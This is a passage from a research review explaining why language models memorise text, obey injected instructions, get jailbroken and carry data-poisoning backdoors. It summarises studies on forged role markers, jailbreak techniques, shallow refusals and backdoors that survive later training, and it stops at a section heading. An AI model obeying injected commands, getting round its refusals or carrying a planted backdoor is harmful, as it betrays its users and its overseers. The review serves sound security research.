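Some training passages, such as "98, 99, 100", are so predictable that a model can produce them without having memorised them. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore argues that the high probability a model assigns to a passage is little evidence of memorisation until researchers compare it with the probability of similar text the model never saw.

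They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of the training data and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model got the next ten exactly right for 7.54 percent of the passages from its training data and about 1.84 percent of the new ones. Predictability could therefore account for nearly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When they required 50 correct tokens instead of ten, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The second figure came from a single passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

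To judge an individual passage, they calculate

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (1 + number of unseen passages).

If a model assigns a suspect passage a higher probability than any of 999 unseen passages, the suspect passage's p-value is 1/1,000. A researcher who claims memorisation only at that level will wrongly claim it for at most one unseen passage in 1,000 on average, provided that the 999 passages are comparable to the suspect one.

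The comparison also reveals memorised text that nobody could extract by sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in the training data, including *The Hunger Games*, with a later novel by the same author that wasn't in it. Once they had removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the later *Hunger Games* novel, the model gave no 50-token passage in the four unseen books a probability above 10^−21.

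When *The Da Vinci Code* was compared with its partner, 68.5 percent of it was memorised, while another thriller, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorisation. But the model would produce only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. Producing a passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that the model would also produce within a realistic number of attempts.

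Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated web text and found that, with a large enough dataset, the models reproduced training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. They attributed all the remaining extraction to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen set may have contained near-copies of the training text, and that a negative result from one extraction method doesn't apply to others.

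The two sets of results can be reconciled, because Morris and colleagues studied passages that occurred once, while a bestseller may occur many times in web data. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses this difference to infer a model's size, by subtracting its accuracy on obscure books from its accuracy on famous ones. Together, the results suggest that a typical web page seen once is fairly safe from being memorized, but popular text isn't.

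Most extraction tests give the model only the start of a passage, whereas a working assistant has other text in its context. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this other text affects extraction. It measured the probability that three tuned models gave to the next 32 tokens of about 50,000 web passages, first with the passage's opening alone, then with a related or an unrelated document in front of it. A passage counted as extractable if its probability was above e^−16, or about one in nine million.

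With openings of 32 tokens, Llama-3-8B had 116 extractable passages without a document in the context and 95 with a related one. The overlap between the two sets (the number of passages in both divided by the number in either) was 0.72. With openings of 128 tokens, the counts were 659 and 672, and the overlap was 0.91. Adding text to the context therefore does little to prevent the extraction of strongly memorised passages, but it changes which borderline ones can be extracted.

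So tests on isolated openings miss some passages. Given only the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama-3-8B gave the continuation a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. When the opening followed some retrieved text that included a question about words for lovers of silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700. However, Satvaty and colleagues used a fixed threshold and didn't calibrate it on unseen text, so their counts probably include some predictable passages. In one of their examples, the opening contains a complete forum post and the start of a second copy, so the model only has to keep copying.

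### Continuing whatever pattern the context sets

A model can't store most documents, and the documents it has to predict are usually new to it, so to keep the loss low it has to use the earlier part of a document to predict the rest. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that this works for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. If training makes the loss low enough, no program of limited size can tell the model's next k tokens from the real continuation of a new document.

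Documents come in many kinds, and the model has to infer which kind it has from the text so far. An idealised predictor would weigh up the possibilities:

p(next | context) = Σ p(kind | context) × p(next | kind, context).

As an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of documents with commands in them are transcripts in which somebody carries out 90 percent of the commands. The other 90 percent are texts such as lists of exercises, in which only 10 percent of the commands are carried out. After a single command, the predicted probability that it will be carried out is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the context already contains three commands that were all carried out, each success has multiplied the odds that the document is a transcript by nine. Those odds have therefore risen from 1:9 to 81:1, and the probability that the next command will be carried out is 0.89.

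This is roughly why a base model may respond to one sum with another sum, but will answer it if the context contains several sums with answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, where a model adapts to a task from the context without any change to its weights. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), GPT-3 was the first model to show it clearly. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) traces it directly to the pretraining objective, since any hint in the context that makes the next token less uncertain can lower the loss. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) argues that a base model can approximate a tuned one if its context contains examples from the tuning data.

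The loss has no term for who wrote the context or what authority they had. If a document shows somebody obeying one command after another, a base model will tend to continue with more obedience, even if a stranger wrote the whole document. This isn't an error for a base model, since the document would probably continue that way. It becomes a problem when developers turn the model into an assistant that should obey only some of the people whose words it processes.

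The evidence for this part of the pretraining view is weaker than the evidence on memorisation, partly because models differ in how they use patterns in their context. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule in the prompt gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the one that fitted the rule. More importantly, an ordinary email with one injected command contains no example of anyone obeying a command. A base model might continue it with Dana's signature, or with another command. In-context learning explains how a model can obey before anyone has tuned it to do so, but not why an assistant would obey a single sentence in Dana's email.

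## The instruction-tuning argument: obedience learned without regard to source

Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that carries out requests. According to the instruction-tuning argument, the model learns to carry out requests regardless of their source, because few training examples give it any reason to check who is asking.

### What the examples reward

The loss in instruction tuning depends only on how well the model predicts the good response. Suppose a prompt asks for three uses of vinegar and the response lists them. A model could produce this list because it carries out every request in its context, or because it carries out the user's requests and treats all other text as information. The prompt contains only one request, so both policies give the same response and the same loss. Training can favour the more careful policy only if the two policies would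 give different responses to some examples. For instance, a prompt could ask for a summary of an email that contains a request, and the good response would mention that request without carrying it out.

The argument assumes that tuning data contain few examples like this. That's plausible, since people write tuning examples mainly to show a model being helpful. But it's hard to check because companies rarely publish the data. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on examples with injections in the data, attacks succeeded far less often. Such examples clearly matter, but the result doesn't prove that their absence created the weakness.

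Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt note in *Jailbroken* (2023) that developers also penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A line in Dana's email asking for a rhyming summary is also harmless. Unless the model has learned that Dana has no authority over it, ignoring her request closely resembles the refusals that developers penalised.

### Larger models and injected commands

If injection exploits a model's skill at following instructions, models that follow instructions better should be easier to inject. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues found early evidence of this in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They ran a public contest for tasks that language models do worse on as developers train them with more computing power. Contestants submitted 99 tasks, and one of the 11 winners tested prompt injection.

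In each of its 1,000 prompts, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions they contain. The prompt gives several worked examples, then a sentence that is itself a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. The model should copy the command, and McKenzie and colleagues measured the model's loss on the correct copy.

The smallest models had a high loss, apparently because they couldn't do the task. The loss fell as training grew to about 10^21 arithmetic operations, then rose again in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues think that the mid-sized models continued the pattern in the examples, while the larger ones began to obey the command. The large models with the highest losses belonged to two tuned series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which fits the idea that tuning makes the problem worse.

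However, untuned models also got worse with scale, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had tuned its models on dialogue, but the prompts were plain text without role markers. The loss can also rise without much change in what a model writes. If the probability of the correct copy falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the loss rises from 1.6 to 3.9 (in natural logs), but the model would usually be wrong either way.

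*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the trend reversed in still larger models on six of the contest's eleven tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that performance on the injection task instead improved at first and then got worse.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that size alone solves the problem either. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on injections in plain words. The 8-billion-parameter model obeyed 20.4 percent of the injections that called for a harmful action and 41.6 percent of those that tried to steal data. The 32-billion-parameter model obeyed 37.6 and 75.0 percent. This is only one pair of models, and the larger one may have obeyed more often simply because it is better at using tools. Peng and colleagues' model had 27 billion parameters, so a model of about this size can resist most injections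 if its training includes them.

### The same marker as different tokens

Zhan and colleagues' main experiment offers more direct evidence of what tuning teaches models about sources. They found that vLLM, a common program for running open models, turns a typed imitation of a role marker into the real reserved token, while some other software splits it into ordinary tokens. In Qwen3, for example, the twelve characters of one marker can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the text in the log is identical either way.

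They could therefore change the tokens while keeping the text the same. They took their cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a simulated tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and placed this instruction inside a forged system message. The attack succeeded if the model then called the tool the attacker wanted. They tested each model on 400 cases in which this tool would do direct harm and 400 in which it would steal the user's data.

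Splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which might change a model's behaviour on its own. To control for this, Zhan and colleagues made a version that kept the reserved tokens but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt was just as long. They then calculated

gap = success rate with reserved markers at matched length − success rate with split markers,

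using the same cases on both sides. They ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. These are the success rates in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Attack type | Model | Role labels in plain words | Split | Reserved, matched length | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
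| Direct harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Direct harm | GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Direct harm | Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Data stealing | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Data stealing | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| Data stealing | GLM-4.5 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Data stealing | Seed-OSS-36B | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

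The extra length had little effect. On three of the four model families, splitting the markers lowered the injection's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 98.2 to 39.7 percent, lower than when the injection had only plain-word labels such as "System:".

On Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8 points for direct harm, and there was no significant gap for data stealing. Most of the marker's effect on this model came from its wording. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by another 39 points, but changed the other families' rates by less than 5. Qwen3-8B also writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, success with split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent and the gap widened to about 50 points. With reasoning, the model can apparently infer from the text that a new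 message has begun, but a reserved marker has its effect without any reasoning.

They also looked for the source of the effect inside the model by keeping the reserved tokens and replacing only the vectors that the model looks up for them. On Llama, replacing each marker's vector with the average of its pieces' vectors lowered success from 98.2 to 58.4 percent. Using the vector of a different reserved token lowered it only to 96.1 percent. The effect therefore depends on the vector, not the marker's particular number.

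Their explanation is that reserved markers appear in post-training only where one message ends and another begins, so the model can learn to treat them as a signal that a new turn has started and may contain instructions. A forged marker encoded as a reserved token triggers the same response. This is an interpretation, but another test supports it. When they forged a user message instead of a system message, the gap on Qwen3-8B and Llama changed by less than 3 points. The new turn seems to affect these two models more than the supposed author's rank does. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap shrank by 25 points.

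If models learn this signal in post-training, base models should lack it. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't count their tool calls in the usual way. Instead they supplied the start of a tool call and compared the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. They then calculated how much more the reserved markers favoured the attacker's tool than the split markers did, over 200 cases:

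| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

A difference of 0.68 means reserved markers roughly doubled the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's (e^0.68 ≈ 2). In the base version of Seed-OSS-36B, they divided those odds by about 13. Tuning strengthened the preference for reserved markers in all three pairs, and no base model had a clear preference for them.

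This is good evidence that post-training creates the preference, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning in particular does, because the tuned models had been through all of post-training. The logits are also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. Seed-OSS-36B had a smaller logit difference than Qwen3-8B but a far larger gap in successful attacks.

In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, and the probability that the model picked the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. They concluded that attacks like this rely on text that looks like a tag, not on reserved tokens. When Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement, the probability with reserved markers was above 99 percent in every Qwen3-8B case they used, yet splitting the markers lowered the attack's actual success rate by 54 points. The measurement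 probably missed this drop because it starts the tool call for the model and records only which tool the model picks, so it leaves out cases in which the model would have called no tool. On Llama, splitting the markers lowered even the measured probability, from 95.5 to 55.7 percent.

The effect was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete multi-step tasks. The gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attack. All these results concern open models that people run on their own computers and don't cover hosted services that reject marker text in users' messages.

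An existing software option splits forged markers, but only if the model's settings list them as special. In 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models on the sharing site Hugging Face, it misses tokens used for tool calls and their results. Even where splitting works, it isn't a complete defence, because an attacker who searches for other spellings can regain most of the success that splitting took away.

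A strong response to reserved markers is useful if only trusted software can insert them, because it helps the model tell Maria's message from Dana's email. It also shows that tuning can teach a model to treat identical text differently depending on how the software encodes it, contrary to the strongest versions of the architecture argument. The response becomes dangerous when software turns a stranger's typing into a reserved token. But that encoding mistake can't explain why Llama followed about half of the injections that had no reserved markers, and Dana's ordinary English sentence is closer to those.

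### When obedience competes with safety

Tuning also teaches models to refuse some requests. Jailbreaks show how well this training withstands the models' tendency to obey, but they are only indirect evidence of why injections work.

Wei and colleagues blame jailbreaks on two problems with safety training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train the same model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe. If a user adds an innocent-looking instruction about how the answer should begin, the model follows it because training penalised refusals of harmless instructions. Once the answer has opened agreeably, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so the model tends to continue answering.

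To test this, they used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of the requests when they were sent unchanged and 22 percent when it was also told to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. With a plain greeting as the opening, the rate was 6 percent. Rules against using the usual wording of a refusal raised the rate to 25 percent, and reversing those rules brought it to zero. The content of the added instructions therefore mattered, not just their presence.

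Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training didn't cover. When the requests and answers used a common text encoding, GPT-4 complied 34 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied only 3 percent of the time, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded requests, so GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to them.

Training against particular attacks had limited benefits. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack in the study. But at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

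Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models would solve either problem. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Even during safety training, its objective rewarded staying close to the base model and predicting pretraining text well, so the objective itself traded safety off against these other goals. But the researchers couldn't inspect how GPT-4 or Claude had been trained, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

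Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model could resist separately. The success of these combinations fits the hypothesis, but they might also succeed if each technique weakened the model's refusal a little.

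Both problems have close parallels in prompt injection. Dana's email creates a conflict between the goals of following instructions and obeying only Maria. And a model can follow instructions in many languages and formats, while its training to ignore injected instructions may cover only a few of those languages and formats.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training can also appear to work while changing very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared tuned models with their base models at each position of a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

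D(t) = Σ p_tuned(v) log [p_tuned(v) / p_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry v, and both models receive the harmful request and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Tuning had taught the models how to start a refusal, but once a harmful answer was under way, they behaved much like their base models.

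The opening tokens of an answer have a large effect on the rest of it, even without tuning. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 requests. When Qi and colleagues began its answers with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The model had learned in pretraining that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing.

So tuning can make a model seem safe by changing only how it starts. The probability of a harmful answer h is

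P(h | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest of h | request, first token).

If a model is very unlikely to begin a harmful response, it is very unlikely to produce a complete one, however likely it would be to continue after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues think that ordinary tuning therefore puts little pressure on how the model continues after such an opening. People who write tuning examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that developers could penalise. Similarly, if the tuning examples contain no requests from strangers, training doesn't penalise a model that would obey them.

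When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama-2 model continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0 percent. They then trained it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 percent, and the model did only slightly worse on a test of general usefulness. An attack that uses optimised text in the prompt had worked on 36.5 and 65.6 percent of requests in two test sets, and after the training it worked on 18 to 19 percent.

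The same shallowness helps explain why further training can undo safety so quickly. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In a related experiment, the rate was 88.9 percent after ordinary training on harmful examples, but 4.6 percent when Qi and colleagues kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's.

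Later work traces the pattern partly to the training loss. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens produce stronger training signals because they influence all the predictions after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that derives shallow alignment from a model's tendency to continue a response the way it started. Under the theorem's assumptions, training mostly changes the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. If this is right, shallow refusals result from next-token training as well as from a poor choice of examples. Developers can still improve the examples, and the theorem suggests using ones that interrupt harmful answers at later positions, much as Qi and colleagues did.

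A model may also recognise more harm than its answers suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers interrupt a harmful answer by inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant message, the model's internal vectors at those tokens clearly indicate the harm. The signal is clearer when the tokens are inserted later in the answer. So shallow training may leave a model able to recognise harm but unlikely to stop once it has started a harmful answer.

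Some researchers now try to use the early tokens' influence. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes defences that protect the first few tokens during training or generation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and trains a model to assess the request and write down a decision before responding. The tuned model then differs from the untuned one throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the two gradually converge afterwards.

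## The training-data argument: strangers can write what models learn

The training-data argument concerns what outsiders can add to a model's training data, rather than what developers leave out of their instruction-tuning examples. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and many developers get their instruction-tuning examples from volunteers or contractors.

Data poisoning means placing text in a training set to change what a model learns. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the context contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Dana has to write to Maria to attack her assistant by email, but a poisoner can publish text months before the model exists, without knowing who Maria is.

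Open data can't be the main cause of prompt injection or extraction, because both happen without poisoning. Dana's email doesn't rely on anything she placed in the training data, and models recite web pages that nobody planted. But a poisoner can produce similar failures on purpose by making a model carry out a stranger's command or recite a stranger's text.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training set. Suppose an attack works when 250 documents in a training set of a million are poisoned, or 0.025 percent. If success depends on that share, an attacker needs to poison 250,000 documents in a set of a billion, and large models are safer because they train on more text. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 are still enough, and a larger training set offers no protection and gives attackers more places to publish.

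Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

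The backdoor they chose was harmless: the model should write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this with perplexity,

perplexity = 2^(average loss per token in bits),

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

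The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the data. To control that share of the largest model's data, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the extra clean text. Another possible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

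They also trained an existing Pythia model further so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. When they put the same backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller dataset, success passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a formula they fitted to these results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is hardly any growth. They warn that other formulas might fit as well.

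These results have limits. Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. Most importantly, the main experiment measured the backdoor straight after pretraining, before any of the later training that commercial models go through.

### Why poisoned instructions worked better than poisoned examples

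Instruction tuning can change a model's behaviour with only about 10,000 conversations. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) argues that this efficiency also helps attackers, especially when anonymous volunteers supply the examples. In its experiments, 1 to 10 percent of the 52,000 training examples, or as few as 520, had poisoned responses. One attack made models mention a fast-food brand in unrelated answers, and another made them refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. The models' text remained about as fluent as before.

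Under the brand attack, larger models in the OPT family, which Meta released in 2022, mentioned the brand more often than smaller ones, but a mid-sized model learned the refusals fastest. The newer Llama-2-7B resisted the brand attack better than two older models of similar size when at most 5 percent of the data was poisoned.

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared attacks that change the text in training items with attacks that change only the instruction. They used four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, in which each training item has an instruction, a text and a correct label. An attack succeeded if its trigger made the model give the attacker's chosen label to a text that should have had a different one. The best attack on the instructions succeeded 95.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 46.0 percent for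 the best attack on the texts.

They suspect that tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the texts they apply to. One of their comparisons, which used the same sentence as the trigger in different places, supports this. The average success rate was 21.2 percent when the sentence was in the text, 35.6 percent when they inserted it into the instruction, and 65.6 percent when it replaced the whole instruction. The position of the trigger therefore seems to matter, but much of the advantage came from replacing the instruction entirely, which also removes the words that describe the task.

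A backdoor in an instruction can also spread more easily, since it doesn't depend on what the text is about. Xu and colleagues found that it often carried over to 15 other datasets they hadn't poisoned. This fits the instruction-tuning argument, because training that makes instructions more influential also makes a bad instruction more useful to an attacker.

### Planting text for a model to recite

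In most of these attacks, the model learns a general behaviour. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could instead make a model memorise an exact string. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-weight Google model, on coding questions and answers, and some of the answers contained a random cryptographic key. If the model reproduced the key in its code, a programmer who used that code would be encrypting data with a key the attacker already knew.

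As with Dana's phone number, the model can predict the key only by storing it, which takes about 595 bits for 100 random letters and digits (100 × log₂ 62). In the settings where training adjusted the most weights, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly, but less than 10 percent of the longer keys. When the researchers slightly reworded the triggering request, the model didn't output the key.

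Lin and colleagues suggest that random sampling could still produce the longer keys, because the full response had a low perplexity, 1.12 in the best case for a 1,000-character key. But if that response had 500 tokens, its probability would be 1.12^−500, or about 2 × 10^−25, so sampling would almost never produce it.

The experiment also repeated the poisoned text many times. A fifth of the 1,000 training examples were copies of a single poisoned example, and the model went through the dataset 100 times, so it processed the key about 20,000 times. The experiment shows that an attacker can deliberately exploit the way models store repeated text, but it provides little evidence about how easily they could do so with a few web pages.

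### How much poison gets past the filters

Before training, developers extract the main text from each page they download, then discard pages that look like spam, aren't in the right language or score badly on quality. Poisoned text has no effect unless it gets through these steps.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on somebody else's web page would survive. They simulated the comments on archived pages instead of posting any, and calculated

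P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

Graf and colleagues' estimates were 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, which multiply to about 0.13 percent. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set (0.067 percent). An attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments to reach 0.13 percent, and would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many pages, but they didn't test websites' defences against bots, and they used only one set of filters.

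The filters removed almost 95 percent of the pages with planted comments, but mostly not because of the comments. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2 percent compared with 5.5 percent). The filters evaluate whole documents, and a short comment changes a page very little. Some sources of poison fail completely. Text in automated adverts, for instance, doesn't appear in the version of the page that crawlers save.

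Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims favouring one company over another. Filtering therefore works best against poisoned text that looks strange. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents to get through, a filter that catches 99 percent of them means the attacker must submit 100 times as many. This could stop someone who can write on only a few pages, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

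### Does later training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train the model on material they control more closely, and some evidence suggests that this can weaken a backdoor planted in the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned Pythia model further training in which it answered German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor. But these examples specifically discouraged the model from answering in German, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples to counter it.

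Training can sometimes remove a backdoor without targeting it. When Lin and colleagues trained their poisoned model on ordinary coding questions, it no longer produced any part of the key. They contrast this with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which found that backdoors survived safety training. One difference is that Lin and colleagues required the model to produce an exact key, while the earlier study counted a backdoor as working if the model produced a short phrase or any code with a security flaw. A few missing characters make a key useless, but a general tendency to write insecure code doesn't depend on reproducing an exact string.

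In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attack still worked 74 to 100 percent of the time after further training on other tasks. A preference-trained version of Llama-2 was harder to poison than the base model, and adding clean worked examples to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate further. The comparison with the base model suggests that preference training can make a model more resistant to later poisoning, but it doesn't show that this training can remove an existing backdoor.

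Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that pretraining backdoors can survive later training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then used instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run one fixed command chosen by the attacker.

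They tested two triggers. One was a kind of ordinary text that some users' requests would naturally contain. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, which combines poisoning with prompt injection. These are the percentages of prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size | Ordinary text | Rare string |
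|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates look high. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8 percent would produce the 92.7 percent rate. Still, if the trigger comes up often, the attacker needs only one success.

For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0 percent after instruction tuning, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. It had been low before instruction tuning because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format. So the clean training didn't remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor usable. Models without poison never ran the command. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

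But these results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to control a commercial agent. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts containing the rare string, even with 32 attempts at each. They trained only one model with that amount of poison, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a backdoor needs far more poison to trigger a specific action after realistic training than to produce gibberish straight after pretraining.

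The effect of model size is also unclear. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how much more often models preferred the favoured company. With 0.1 percent poison, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model, with 65 million weights, and their largest, with 1.3 billion. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest kept about 40 percent of this shift and the largest about 14 percent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models ended up with stronger backdoors.

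The two studies planted very different things, which may explain the disagreement. Instruction tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could easily change how a model compares two companies. It contains few examples with a backdoor's trigger, so it may leave the model's response to that trigger unchanged.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean instruction tuning greatly reduced the success of backdoors in software-engineering agents, but later reinforcement learning could preserve the remaining backdoor behavior and sometimes strengthened it. Text that isn't designed as a backdoor can also have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining data described AI systems behaving well remained better behaved than the comparison models after identical instruction tuning and preference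 training.

Developers therefore can't count on later training to clean up whatever they took from the web. They can give more weight to trusted sources, but Hu and colleagues doubt that filters will catch everything and think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

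## The deployment argument: the fault lies in what models are trusted to do

According to the deployment argument, safeguards belong outside the model, such as a check on an agent's commands before they run. A model that obeys Dana's email has only produced text, which does little harm until other software acts on it. The people who built that software chose what the model could read and which tools it could use.

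### The lethal trifecta

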